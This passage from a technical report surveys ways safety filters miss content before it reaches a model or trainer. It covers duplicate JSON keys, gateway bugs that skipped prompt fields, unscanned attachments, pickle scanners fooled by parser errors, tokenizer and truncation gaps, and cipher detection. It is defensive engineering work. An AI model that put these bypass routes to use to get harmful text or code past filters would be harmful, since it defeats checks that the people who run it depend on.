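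If a JSON record repeats a key, and the filter keeps the first value while the data loader keeps the last, the filter approves one sentence and the model trains on another. Both kinds of parser are in common use. Most machine-learning software is written in Python, whose standard parser silently ignores all but the last value, according to its documentation. Bishop Fox found a fast parser for the Go language that keeps the first. Hatlen (2017), in *Bug #86866 Use last-wins strategy for duplicate keys in JSON objects*, reported that the MySQL database also kept the first and asked that it keep the last instead. Upgrading a parser can also change the result. According to Trail of Bits' *Unexpected security footguns in Go's parsers* (2025), Go's older standard parser keeps the last value, but its second version rejects the input.

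Bishop Fox built a small web shop to show the consequences. A Python program checked each order, then forwarded the original text to a payment program written in Go. The researcher repeated the key for the quantity of one item, and the shop charged $300 for goods worth $700. The Python program could have forwarded its own parsed copy of the order, but forwarding the original text seemed simpler and just as safe. Safety filters for training data often work the same way. They return a verdict and leave the file unchanged, so the trainer has to parse it again.

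Two studies have measured how often parsers disagree. *Cross-Language Differential Testing of JSON Parsers* (Möller, Weißberg and colleagues, 2024) compared the output of 22 parsers given the same valid JSON. Since the standard often provides no correct answer, the team used a vote among a group of parsers to decide whether two outputs meant the same thing. They found differences ranging from the rounding of numbers to the keys and values of objects. *Cross-language fuzzing framework for JSON parsers* (Kivalo and Ginzboorg, 2026) tested 41 parsers and found exploitable discrepancies in 59.7 percent of the pairs tried. The starting inputs came from known trouble spots, so the figure means that most pairs disagree about some odd input, not that they disagree about most files. The team also examined about 20 open-source projects. In HAProxy, a widely used front server, the functions that look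 up JSON values disagreed with the servers behind it in most cases.

Rejecting records with repeated keys removes the ambiguity. If a key appears only once, its value is both the first and the last, so all the parsers in the table return the same sentence. Python's parser has an option, `object_pairs_hook`, that passes all of an object's key-value pairs to a function before any are discarded, and that function can raise an error when it finds a repeated key. The function has to compare keys after the parser has decoded escape sequences, because JSON allows more than one spelling of the same character. A team would run this check once, when a file arrives, before the filter or the trainer reads it.

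Repairing records with repeated keys is riskier than rejecting them. Bishop Fox found a Java parser that returned a repeated key's first value when queried but wrote out the last when saving the object, and a C++ parser that wrote out both. Parsing and saving a record again can therefore preserve the problem. Rejecting these records does little harm by comparison, because a program that builds its records as Python dictionaries cannot repeat a key by accident.

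Möller and colleagues recommend stricter standards such as I-JSON, which forbids repeated names. I-JSON also discourages very large numbers, which can cause errors if a filter stores its results by record number. Many parsers hold numbers in a format that is exact only up to about nine quadrillion. Record numbers 12345678901234567 and 12345678901234568 are then read as the same number, so a loader could apply one record's approval to the other. Storing record numbers as text avoids this.

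### Fields that filters skip in live systems

The best public evidence about skipped fields comes from deployed AI systems, where filters check requests as users send them. These cases show how a filter can miss part of its input, but none is a breach of a training pipeline. Most involve gateways, which are programs that an organization uses to send requests to different models. A gateway is a convenient place for a safety filter because every request passes through it.

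VulDB's *BerriAI litellm Completions banned_keywords.py async_pre_call_hook authorization* (2026), published on June 21, is the official record of a flaw in versions 1.82.0 to 1.82.5 of LiteLLM, a popular open-source gateway. The flaw affected a check for banned keywords. Chat requests carry a list of messages, but the older completions interface takes a single text in a field called "prompt", which the check did not protect. The code probably looked for messages and found none. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-12797*, administrators believed that their blocklist and content checks were active when no validation was running. Red Hat rated the flaw 4.3 out of 10 because it gives an attacker no way to run code or steal data, while VulDB rated it 6.3 on the same scale. Both scores measure danger to a computer system. The flaw is more serious for a team that relies on the filter to keep harmful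 text away from a model, because the filter would not block banned keywords in completions requests.

LiteLLM had a similar problem with another request format, the Responses API. According to LiteLLM's *v1.91.3* release notes, text filters had been "scanning an empty payload". The shared code that collected text for the filters did not recognize the types of parts that this format uses to hold text. LiteLLM's *v1.90.4* lists the products that relied on this code, including filters from Lakera, IBM and Microsoft's Azure. Running two of them would not have helped, because both received the same empty text. A filter that treats empty text as clean will accept every such request. A pipeline can guard against this by raising an alarm whenever a record contains text but the filter receives none.

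GitLab's advisory *GHSA-4gph-2hhr-5mwg* (May 19, 2026) describes how the Envoy AI Gateway misread messages in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which AI systems use to call outside tools. MCP field names are case-sensitive, so "name" and "Name" are different fields, and only "name" has a meaning. Envoy ignored case when it matched field names. If a message contained both spellings, Envoy could take the value of "Name", put it in the "name" field, and forward the result as a new, valid message. An earlier check that followed the protocol would have approved the original value of "name", not the one Envoy forwarded.

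Akhavani and colleagues' remedy for web firewalls had been a program that rewrote each request before the firewall read it. Envoy, however, rewrote messages that an earlier component might already have checked. GitLab rates the flaw low in severity, with a score of 3.7, and version 0.6.0 fixes it.

The libraries that Envoy used were part of the cause. Docker's *CVE-2026-27896* describes the same behavior in the official MCP library for Go, which relied on Go's standard JSON parser. The Python and TypeScript versions distinguish case, so two systems using official libraries could still disagree. The Go library switched to a case-sensitive parser in version 1.3.1. Rejecting every field that the format does not define would also have caught these messages. Trail of Bits notes that Go programs can turn on this option, which is off by default. A check for repeated keys would have missed the messages,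 because "name" and "Name" are different strings.

Filters also skip text by design. Kong, another gateway, can send requests to Model Armor, Google's service for checking prompts and answers. By default, it submits only the last user message. Kong's *AI GCP Model Armor* recommends keeping this setting "for highest accuracy", because combining several messages makes the verdicts less reliable. This is reasonable in an ordinary live chat, where each user message is the last one when it arrives, so all of them get checked.

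A live filter set to read only the latest user message can check each user message as it arrives, but a training record arrives all at once, so the filter would read only the last user message in it. In the conversation with Marv, the sarcastic chatbot from OpenAI's guide, it would read the user's request for more sarcasm and skip the system message, the first question and both of Marv's replies, including the one the model learns to imitate. A team that reused this filter on training data would leave most of a long conversation unchecked, even though the filter worked as documented. Live systems have a weaker form of this problem, because a program that calls a model can usually supply the earlier messages itself, and the filter would not read them.

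Other exclusions are easy to miss in documentation. Fiddler's filter, which works with LiteLLM, accepts tool definitions, images, headers and metadata but never scans them. Tool definitions describe the outside programs a model can call and how to call them. They contain ordinary sentences, and many chat templates insert them into the model's input. If a training set for agents includes these definitions, the model learns from text the filter never scanned.

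### Attachments that a filter cannot open

A record may also contain a document, or only a reference to one. If the filter cannot read the contents, it can either block the document (fail closed) or let it through (fail open).

According to LiteLLM's *Google Cloud Model Armor*, LiteLLM has extracted documents such as PDFs and spreadsheets from requests and sent them to Model Armor since version 1.92.0. By default, it blocks a request if the document is too large to scan, if its encoding is damaged, or if the request contains only a web address or file number. In the last case, LiteLLM has no document contents to send.

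The default has two gaps. LiteLLM blocks only attachments it recognizes as documents, and it lets images through unscanned because this part of Model Armor does not support them. It also identifies documents by their declared format or filename extension, which gives little protection against a polyglot file. Customers can also turn the blocking off. Some will have good reason to, because Google's own Vertex AI platform recommends sending references, and the default blocks all of them. One setting exempts only references from blocking. Another also lets through oversized and damaged documents and ignores errors from Model Armor.

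Teams that prepare training data have the same choice but less pressure to fail open. A user notices a blocked request at once, while a pipeline can set aside a thousand unreadable records and continue with the rest. Someone should still check why the filter could not read them, particularly if the trainer can.

### Scanners for model files

As well as data, developers often download a model that someone else has published and build on it. Many such models are stored in pickle, Python's own format for saving objects. A pickle file is a small program whose instructions Python runs one after another to rebuild the saved object. An attacker can include instructions that run other code on the user's computer. Hugging Face, a website that hosted 2.7 million models in April 2026, therefore runs scanners that warn users about malicious files.

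*PICKLEFUZZER* (Applegate and Kellas, 2026) studied whether the scanners and Python read pickle files the same way. Python comes with three programs that interpret pickle. Two load files, one written in Python and a faster one in C. The third only lists a file's instructions, and all the public scanners known to Applegate and Kellas depend on it. No official specification exists, so none of the three is correct by definition.

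PickleFuzzer repeats three steps. It generates a valid pickle file of up to about 20 random instructions, using a grammar the researchers worked out by reading the three programs. It gives the file to all three programs in identical conditions, replacing anything the file tries to import with harmless stand-ins. Then it compares the results. A discrepancy exists if one program reports an error and another does not, or if the two loaders finish with different contents in memory.

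In a week of testing, PickleFuzzer produced more than 42 million files that caused a disagreement about errors and 1,500 that left different contents in memory, but these revealed only 13 distinct discrepancies. It found all 13 in the first six minutes and nothing new for the rest of the week. A second run of 12 hours, with much larger inputs, found one more.

Four of the 14 discrepancies could let a malicious file past a scanner. In each, the listing program stops with an error on a file that at least one loader accepts. The scanner then has no instructions to examine and may report no dangerous content. Researchers had already discovered malicious models on Hugging Face that exploited this kind of failure. A scanner that blocked every file that caused an error would prevent this.

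Applegate and Kellas reported all 14 discrepancies to Python's developers, who had released fixes for six by the time the paper appeared. The fixes covered three of the four dangerous discrepancies, and the fourth remained open. The developers decided that some of the others were not worth the additional checks. Because there was no specification, it was often unclear which program should change.

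A researcher who had not seen these results spent about 60 hours reading the code and also found 14 discrepancies, ten of which were the same. One of the four that PickleFuzzer had missed closely resembles the Android signature bug, because the C loader treats a very large length as a positive number while the other two programs treat it as negative. PickleFuzzer did not happen to generate a large enough number, so its week without new findings did not mean that none remained.

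These scanners look for malicious code, not harmful text, in files that contain models rather than training examples. Of the evidence so far, PickleFuzzer's is the closest to a training pipeline, because developers load these files when they start to fine-tune a published model.

### Content that changes after the check

Two identical programs can produce different results if they receive different data. To save storage and avoid redistributing other people's work, some publishers of image datasets distribute only captions and web addresses, and each user downloads the pictures. If the filter downloads a picture in March and the trainer downloads from the same address in September, they may receive different pictures. The site's owner may have replaced the picture, or the domain may have expired and passed to a new owner, who now controls what every old link returns. A server can also send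 different files to different visitors on the same day.

Security engineers call this a gap between the time of check and the time of use. The usual protection is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file's bytes. With a secure hash function such as SHA-256, changing one byte produces a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. The filter's operator stores each picture's hash with the filter's result. The trainer recomputes the hash after downloading and discards any picture whose hash does not match the stored one.

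The hash must come from the bytes that the filter read. A publisher may include hashes from the day it collected the addresses, and these show that a picture has not changed since then, but not that anyone checked it. A hash also does not prevent a parser differential, since the record about basalt and herons has the same hash whichever way it is parsed.

Hash checks also reject files with harmless changes. If a website compresses its pictures again, their hashes no longer match, even though the pictures look the same. The usable dataset shrinks a little each year as sites change or disappear. Some programs compare pictures by appearance, using a fingerprint that tolerates small differences, but an altered picture can pass if it is similar enough to the original. A team with enough storage can avoid most of these losses by downloading each file once and giving the filter and the trainer the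 same saved copy.

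## Tokenization differences

A filter and a trainer can read the same sentence from the same field of a file and still process different input, because each converts the sentence into tokens with its own tokenizer. If the tokenizers differ only in where they split words, the mismatch does little harm to the filter. It can do much more harm if a tokenizer rewrites characters, replaces them with a placeholder, or treats them as a command.

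### How byte-pair encoding splits a word

Most current language models use byte-pair encoding, which *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes in two stages. To build the tokenizer, a program splits a large body of text into bytes, the small units in which computers store text (a plain English letter takes one). It then repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighboring units into a new unit and adds that unit to the vocabulary, until the vocabulary is large enough, often more than 100,000 units. To encode a new text, the tokenizer splits it into bytes and applies the same merges in the same order.

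A toy tokenizer with only three merges would encode the word "tomato" like this:

| Merge rule | Result |
|---|---|
| (start) | t · o · m · a · t · o |
| 1. t + o → to | to · m · a · to |
| 2. a + to → ato | to · m · ato |
| 3. m + ato → mato | to · mato |

The tokenizer then looks up each piece in its vocabulary. If the entries are a = 1, m = 2, o = 3, t = 4, to = 5, ato = 6 and mato = 7, the pieces "to" and "mato" become 5 and 7, and the model receives only those numbers, not the letters.

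The shorter pieces remain in the vocabulary, so eight different token sequences spell "tomato". They include to · m · ato, or 5, 2, 6, and the six single letters. The tokenizer always produces 5, 7, which is the canonical tokenization, and the other seven are non-canonical. The number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the length of the text. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "revolution", which a real vocabulary might hold as one token but could also spell as re · v · ol · ution or as ten letters.

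Decoding joins the pieces, so all eight sequences decode to "tomato". Encoding "tomato" always gives 5, 7. A program that decodes 5, 2, 6 and encodes the result therefore ends up with a different sequence for the same text.

Non-canonical tokenization hardly matters for a stored document, which a tokenizer normally encodes once, canonically. Non-canonical sequences come mostly from models, which generate one token at a time and may well write "tomato" as "to", "m" and "ato". They also appear when developers change a tokenizer after pretraining. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) reports that some developers now remove redundant tokens or switch to a tokenizer that suits a new language better. The model then receives text split differently than it was in pretraining.

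### What the filter loses

Suppose the filter's tokenizer instead learned the merges m + a, t + o, and to + ma, in that order. It would split "tomato" into toma · to. The filter would still receive the whole word, so a difference in vocabulary alone doesn't remove any content. But the filter can't correctly decode the trainer's token IDs with its own vocabulary. If that vocabulary lists ma as 5 and toma as 7, the filter would decode the trainer's sequence 5, 7 as "matoma".

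The two tokenizers may also split the same text into different numbers of tokens. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) compares the tokenizers of DeBERTa, a model often used for classification, and Llama Guard, a guard model from Meta. Random sequences of 20 DeBERTa tokens became about 35 Llama Guard tokens. Ordinary sentences would probably differ less, but even a smaller gap matters when a length limit is set in tokens.

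Unicode normalization can change the text. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, often allows two ways to write what looks like the same character. For example, "é" can be a single character or an "e" followed by a separate accent. Some tokenizers first convert these variants to a standard form, while others encode the bytes as received. More aggressive normalization also replaces special characters with plain ones, so "10² tomatoes" becomes "102 tomatoes", and a filter that normalizes this way can't distinguish 100 tomatoes written as 10² from 102.

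The reverse arrangement, in which only the trainer normalizes the text, is more worrying for safety. The filter receives characters that were rare in its training data, while the model learns from plain words. The filter loses no information, but it receives the text in a form it may not be able to interpret.

A filter loses the most information when its tokenizer has no token for a character. The tokenizer of BERT, a 2018 model that many classifiers still build on, replaces any word containing such a character with a single "unknown" token. If its vocabulary lacked the letter "p", for example, "potato" and "pesto" would both become the unknown token, and the filter could not tell them apart. Byte-level tokenizers avoid this problem because their vocabulary includes every possible byte. With other tokenizers, a pipeline can easily count unknown tokens and set aside any record in which the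 filter's tokenizer produces one.

Both of these problems, normalization and unknown tokens, are deductions from how the tokenizers work rather than incidents in a training pipeline.

The last difference concerns control tokens, which a vocabulary reserves for signals such as the end of a document or, in a chat template, the start of a speaker's turn. Each control token also has a written spelling. If that spelling occurs in a document, some software converts it into the control token, and other software encodes it as ordinary text. A filter built on a different model will usually encode it as text, because its tokenizer isn't set up to recognize the other model's control tokens. The filter therefore misses a boundary that the trained model receives.

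Models sometimes spell out a control token in ordinary tokens when they generate answers. In *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, Dong and Qin (2026) decoded and re-encoded thousands of model-generated answers and had to exclude those containing such spelled-out tokens from their count of harmless differences.

### Re-tokenization drift

The best-measured tokenization mismatch occurs in reinforcement learning and doesn't involve safety filters. In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers, a program scores them, and a trainer makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more likely. The program that generates the answers, called the inference engine, is usually separate from the trainer. The trainer needs the exact tokens the model chose. If the pipeline stores only the text, the trainer has to encode it again and may adjust the probabilities of tokens the model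 never produced.

Engineers call this re-tokenization drift. In October 2025, the team behind Agent Lightning, a Microsoft Research training framework, identified three sources of it in *No More Retokenization Drift*, a post on the blog of the inference engine vLLM.

Some mismatches arise because the same string can be tokenized in several ways. A model may write "HAVING" as H · AVING, while the trainer may encode it as HAV · ING. NVIDIA's *On-Policy Corrections* gives a similar example, in which Ski · nny is re-encoded either as the single token "Skinny" or as Skin · ny.

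Drift also comes from tool calls, the JSON requests that a model writes to use an outside program. Software parses each request into an object and later writes it out again, sometimes in a different form. In an example from LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind* (2026), a model writes compact JSON, and the software adds a space after every comma and colon. Some parsers also repair invalid JSON, as the Agent Lightning team points out, so the model's mistake doesn't reach the trainer and can't be corrected.

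The remaining source of tokenization differences is the chat template. Frameworks ship slightly different templates for the same model, and the inference engine and the trainer may not use the same one.

Of the three, only alternative tokenization always changes the tokens without changing the text. In test cases constructed by Dong and Qin, re-applying a template preserved the text in 2 of 6 cases, and rewriting a tool call preserved it in none of 9. Comparing the two texts would therefore reveal most drift from templates and tool calls, but none from alternative tokenizations.

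### How far drift moves a training update

Engineers generally blame drift for unstable training. NVIDIA warns that a run will typically crash if the mismatch is too large, and Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) describes unexplained spikes in the loss. Dong and Qin set out to measure the effect of the first source of drift alone.

They used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, and trained it to add three-digit numbers. From one saved state of the model they computed an update, the change that training makes to the model's parameters, on a batch of eight answers. They returned to the same state and computed another update on the same answers, this time with some tokens split in two. The text, the scores and everything else stayed the same. For two updates u and v, the distance between them relative to their average length is

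c = ‖u − v‖ / ½(‖u‖ + ‖v‖)

To judge whether a given distance was large, they also computed an update on a different batch of answers to the same kind of problem. Their main measure is a ratio:

R = average c after splitting tokens / average c after changing the batch

An R of 1 means that splitting the tokens moves the update as far as using different data. R was 0.556 when the researchers split one random token per answer, or about one in 25, and 0.945 when they split about a third of the tokens. Splitting the earliest possible token moved the update 1.65 times as far as splitting the latest. R also rose with the number of splits in three larger models.

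The displacements partly pointed in the same direction, so they might not average out over many batches as other noise of this size might. On a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical), their alignment reached 0.145 with a third of the tokens split, compared with 0.009 for the displacements caused by changing the batch.

Giving tokens different weights afterward cannot in general repair the difference. Dong and Qin prove this for a simple model that stores its probabilities in a table. In their smallest example, the possible strings are aa, ab, ba and bb, and the model produces ab and training changes its probability. If each string is one token, all four probabilities are in the same row of the table, so the training step usually also changes the odds of ba against bb. If each letter is a token, those odds are in a separate row, for the letter that follows b, and the step doesn't change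 them. No choice of weights makes the two results agree unless ba and bb are equally likely or the step is zero. Real networks share parameters between such choices, so the proof does not apply to them directly, but all five training objectives that the researchers tried left a substantial displacement.

Real pipelines have far less drift than the experiment created. When Dong and Qin decoded and re-encoded fresh answers from four models, the tokens changed in up to 5.2 percent of answers, and in most settings in fewer than 0.4 percent. Since an affected answer usually differed in two or three tokens, at most 0.08 percent of all tokens changed, whereas the smallest dose in the main experiment was about 3 percent. Most natural changes merged tokens, while the experiment split them.

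The effect on the finished model is uncertain. In 18 pairs of training runs on school mathematics problems, one run in each pair used the original tokens and the other had a tenth of them split. The run with the original tokens finished with the higher score in 14 pairs. Its average advantage across all 18 was 1.6 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from −1.2 to 3.8. In their preregistered analysis, the researchers excluded two pairs and found a clearer advantage of 2.9 points, but they preferred the result for all pairs because the exclusion rule favored the original tokens. Changing the order of the training data alone produced differences with a standard deviation of 9.9 points.

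Re-tokenization can therefore change a single update a lot, but at the rates found in real pipelines it may barely reduce accuracy. The more useful finding for a safety filter is that two components disagreed on up to one answer in twenty even though their texts were identical.

### Token numbers as the shared record

The remedy is to pass the token numbers from generation to training unchanged. vLLM has been able to return them alongside the text since version 0.10.2. Hugging Face summarizes the rule as "never re-encode tokens you've decoded". The pipeline appends each token to a running list as the model produces it, and passes that list to the trainer. It still decodes the tokens, but only to detect and run tool calls, and then discards the text.

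This has become common practice. *ProRL Agent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes NVIDIA's system for training agents, which works this way. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) treats re-tokenization as a mismatch that engineers can eliminate, unlike the small numerical differences between inference engines and trainers, which need a statistical correction.

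Miles, the training framework that LMSYS describes, also checks its own token list. After each conversation, it rebuilds the token sequence from the stored messages and compares it with the list. A strict comparison would flag every harmless change in tokenization, so Miles first checks that the control tokens match, then decodes everything between them and compares the text. It tolerates differences in what the model wrote, because models do not always follow the expected format, but treats any other difference as a bug.

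The method has trouble with agents that rewrite their own history, for instance by replacing a long conversation with a summary. The model then continues from text it never generated in that form. Hugging Face suggests treating everything up to the last rewrite as context and training only on what follows, which can exclude most of a long conversation from training. NVIDIA calls the problem an open research question.

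A safety filter can check text decoded from the same list of token numbers that the model trains on, so that it at least judges the words the model will learn from. With a given tokenizer, a list of token numbers decodes to exactly one text, but the same text can be encoded as more than one list. The filter needs the exact version of the tokenizer that produced the list, because another version may decode the tokens for "tomato" as "matoma".

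### How well models read unusual tokenizations

A model trained only on canonical token sequences can usually still interpret other sequences for the same text. Zheng and colleagues gave three models 20 standard tests, mostly in English, with the questions split at random into smaller tokens than usual or into single characters. Ghosh and Jyothi ran a similar comparison on six tasks in 27 languages.

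| Model | Tests | Performance lost, random split | Performance lost, single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Zheng and colleagues | 6.6% | 9.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Zheng and colleagues | 12.3% | 20.6% |
| OLMo-2-7B | Zheng and colleagues | 26.9% | 38.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Ghosh and Jyothi | 9.9% | 20.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Ghosh and Jyothi | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ghosh and Jyothi | 23.8% | 41.0% |

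Llama-3.1-8B lost about twice as much in the multilingual study. The tasks differ, so language is not the only possible reason, but Ghosh and Jyothi also found within their tests that results in English were comparatively stable and that losses were larger in languages the tokenizer already breaks into many pieces. All these models are small by the standards of late 2026, and stronger models tended to lose less in the tests by Zheng and colleagues, so the leading models may lose less too.

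An unusual split can even improve a model's accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B normally groups the digits of a long number from the left. When Zheng and colleagues grouped them from the right, as people do with commas, its accuracy on sums with ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5 to 70.2 percent.

Models learn to tolerate unusual tokenization gradually and never completely. In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) tracked one model through pretraining and compared its internal states after it read the same text split into different tokens. As training went on, the differences shrank in most layers without disappearing, but grew in the final layer. Zheng and colleagues found that a model with only pretraining treats oddly split text as misspelled and imitates the misspellings, so its answer degenerates into nonsense. After fine-tuning on conversations, it understands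 the question as well as before but answers in normal English.

The effects of individual splits vary widely around the average losses. In *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026) split one token at a time, at 526 places in 20 sentences, and measured how each split changed the probability the model assigned to a fixed continuation. The median split lowered that probability by about a tenth, and the worst lowered it by a factor of about 56. Nearly 40 percent of the splits raised it. Wolf and colleagues also stress that a model can understand re-tokenized text and still respond to it differently. Guard models can likewise be less accurate on non-canonical tokenization. A guard model avoids this problem if it receives text and encodes it with its own tokenizer, which produces the canonical sequence.

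Developers can also make a model more tolerant of unusual tokenization by varying the tokenization of its training examples. Steger and colleagues trained a small Llama model only on canonical token sequences, and it lost 29.8 percent of its accuracy on random ones. Training on varied sequences made the model much more robust without lowering its accuracy on normal text.

Wolf and colleagues prove that varying the tokenization of the text a model must predict raises the lowest loss it can reach, because the model then has to predict the tokenization as well as the words. If "tomato" appeared in its eight tokenizations equally often, each occurrence would add log 8, or about 2.08, to that minimum. Varying only the prompt's tokenization does not raise the minimum, because the model does not have to predict the prompt. In their experiments, this made three families of models more robust but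 somewhat less accurate on standard tests.

### Broken-Token

Tokenization can also help a filter. A tokenizer has long tokens only for strings that were common in the text it learned from, so it breaks anything unusual into short pieces. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) uses this to detect text disguised with a cipher or another encoding. Its filter flags a text that has too few characters per token on average. The paper is unrelated to the similarly titled study by Zheng and colleagues.

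In the paper's example, GPT-4o's tokenizer turns a 613-character passage from a famous speech into 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. After a cipher shifts every letter by three places, the passage is the same length but takes 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token. The threshold for this tokenizer is 2.92 characters per token, so the filter accepts the original and flags the ciphered version. The calculation adds almost no computation if the pipeline tokenizes the text anyway.

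Zychlinski and Kainan tested the method on about 20,000 English prompts from seven public datasets, encoding each in five well-known ways, such as writing it backward. They set a separate threshold for each of four tokenizers, from 2.69 for Qwen 3 to 2.92 for GPT-4o. Overall accuracy was 99.7 to 99.9 percent, and the method worked on texts as short as about three tokens.

The published results do not include a false alarm rate, but they set an upper limit on it. For most encodings, accuracy on equal numbers of ordinary and encoded prompts ranged from 99.4 percent with Gemma 3's tokenizer to 99.8 percent with Llama 3.2's. If every error was a false alarm, the filter wrongly flagged 1.2 percent of ordinary prompts with Gemma 3's tokenizer and 0.4 percent with Llama 3.2's. That is a good result for a test set in which five out of six prompts are encoded. In a training set of a million records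 with 100 encoded ones, the filter would probably find nearly all of the 100, but it might also flag up to 12,000 ordinary records with Gemma 3's tokenizer, or up to 4,000 with Llama 3.2's. A person or a second filter would have to review them.

Real training data could easily produce more false alarms than these prompts did. Qwen's tokenizer gives every digit its own token, so a table of figures would fall far below the threshold. Chinese and Arabic also have few characters per token. Zychlinski and Kainan handle such languages by adding the tokenizer of GPT-2, an older model trained mainly on English. That tokenizer splits many non-Latin characters into several tokens, which makes the text easy to recognize. The filter can then exempt ordinary Chinese, but the researchers did not test it on encoded Chinese or Arabic.

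An average can also hide a short encoded passage in a long normal document. Zychlinski and Kainan therefore propose moving a small window, such as five tokens, along the text and checking each position. They demonstrate this on an example but do not measure its accuracy. A long document contains thousands of such windows, and each could raise a false alarm.

Zychlinski and Kainan recommend the method for both cleaning training data and checking live prompts, but they tested it only on prompts and did not train a model on the filtered data. It flags an encoded recipe as readily as an encoded threat, so it is better for selecting records to inspect than for deciding which to delete. A team that changes tokenizers also has to set the threshold again, because the same text will have a different number of characters per token.

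## Truncation and splitting of long documents

Safety filters often have a lower length limit than training pipelines. Many BERT-family classifiers take 512 tokens at a time, whereas OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepts examples of up to 65,536. If software cuts a long document at the filter's limit, the model may still train on the rest, which no filter has checked.

Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection*, describe such a cut in a real pretraining pipeline. They used XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of BERT, to find well-structured and informative web documents in 20 languages. They scored only the first 512 tokens of each document and assumed these represented the whole. This worked for their purpose, since models trained on the selected text matched the baseline's score on a standard knowledge test with as little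 as 15 percent of the training tokens.

Quality and topic probably show early in most documents. *Efficient Classification of Long Documents Using Transformers* (2022) cites a similar result for EU laws, where a classifier that read only the first 512 tokens outperformed every other model in the comparison. A law's opening pages usually make its subject clear, but a harmful passage can appear anywhere in a document, such as in a reader's comment at the bottom of a web page.

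Safety filters sometimes use the same short-window models. The developers of Apertus, an open Swiss language model, built a toxicity filter on XLM-RoBERTa and removed the 5 percent of documents with the highest toxicity scores in each of nine languages. The language model's training began with a context of 4,096 tokens. *Apertus* (2025) describes the filter's document embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) but not how the team handled documents longer than XLM-RoBERTa's 512-token limit. The team may have truncated them at that limit, but this is unconfirmed.

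### Calculating coverage

Coverage compares what the filter read with what the trainer uses. Let U be the set of tokens that the trainer uses from a document, and R the set of tokens whose text the filter read. Then

coverage = |R ∩ U| / |U|

where the vertical bars mean "the number of tokens in".

For example, a beekeeping guide might have 48,000 characters. The trainer's tokenizer averages four characters per token, so the guide is 12,000 tokens long, and the trainer keeps the first 8,000. The filter accepts 4,000 tokens, but its tokenizer averages only 3.2 characters per token on this text, so it stops after 12,800 characters. Those characters make up 3,200 of the trainer's tokens, so the filter covers 40 percent of the text the trainer keeps. Comparing the two token limits directly would give 50 percent, which is too high because the tokenizers split the text differently.

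| Filter's limit | Characters read | Equivalent in the trainer's tokens | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 of its own tokens | 12,800 | 3,200 | 40% |
| 16,000 bytes | 16,000 | 4,000 | 50% |
| 20,000 characters | 20,000 | 5,000 | 62.5% |
| 40,000 characters | 40,000 | 10,000 | 100% |

The filter in the last row does not finish the guide either, but it reads everything the trainer uses.

The ratios between tokens, characters and bytes vary from document to document. *GneissWeb* (2025), which describes a pretraining dataset, calculates tokens per character and tokens per byte for every document and discards the extreme cases. It sets looser thresholds for some subject categories because the ratios differ by subject. The number of bytes per character also varies by language. A Russian letter takes two bytes and an English letter takes one, so a limit of 16,000 bytes admits only about half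 as many letters of a Russian guide as of an English one.

Equal token limits can cover different amounts of text when systems use different tokenizers. Google's Model Armor now screens up to 65,536 tokens for most kinds of harm, and OpenAI has the same limit for a training example, but the two companies tokenize text differently. An example that just fits OpenAI's limit might therefore exceed Google's, and a team that used Model Armor to check it before uploading it to OpenAI would not get a complete verdict.

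Coverage also depends on which end of the document each program keeps. OpenAI's service drops tokens from the end, so a filter that starts at the beginning reads at least some of the text that the trainer will use. If the trainer instead kept the last 8,000 tokens of the beekeeping guide, the filter in the first row would read none of them.

### When a filter stops early

In mid-2025, Google Cloud's documentation for its Model Armor service listed limits of 2,000 tokens for detecting attempts to manipulate a model, 10,000 for harmful content and 130,000 for sensitive data. Above the limit, according to the documentation, detection became less accurate, "but no error is returned". A developer could therefore submit a text of 10,000 tokens and be told that the manipulation filter had found nothing, but not that it had processed only a fifth of the text.

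Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes* record a change on July 28, 2025 to how most of the filters handle text over the token limit. They would still report a match if they found one, but would otherwise return a "skip" result. Google Cloud's current documentation lists three possible results for every filter with a token limit: match found, no match found, and execution skipped.

The third result is necessary because finding no harmful passage in the first half of a document does not show that the second half is harmless. A match does not have this problem, since one harmful passage makes the whole document harmful, however much of it remains unread. If a pipeline stores only "match" or "no match", it has to record a half-read document as one or the other, and nobody can later tell it apart from a document that the filter read to the end.

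A program that accepts every record except those marked "match found" will also accept the skipped ones. According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor v1 API*, a skip can also result from a server error or a permission problem. An overlong record needs splitting, while a failed request needs another attempt, so the program should read the message that comes with the result. The filter for malicious links scans only the first 256 links in a text, and Google's page describes no special result for a text that contains more.

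Google's limits apply to live prompts and answers. Neither OpenAI's guide nor Microsoft's gives an equivalent limit for the safety check on fine-tuning data, so a customer who uploads a 60,000-token conversation can't tell whether the check covers all of it or only the opening. This omission is not evidence that coverage is low.

Truncation sometimes removes the text that the filter is supposed to judge. kNNGuard is a filter that compares inputs with stored examples, and its default text encoder reads only 256 tokens. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) tested it on a benchmark for detecting false answers, in which each input contained a reference passage, then a question, then the answer. Truncation removed the question and the answer from more than 60 percent of inputs between 257 and 1,000 tokens long, and from all longer ones. The filter's results stayed close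 to chance even without the limit, because the encoder was too crude to detect whether an answer contradicted the passage.

### Deep Ignorance

The usual remedy for a short limit is chunking. The filter judges each piece of the document separately, and a rule combines the results.

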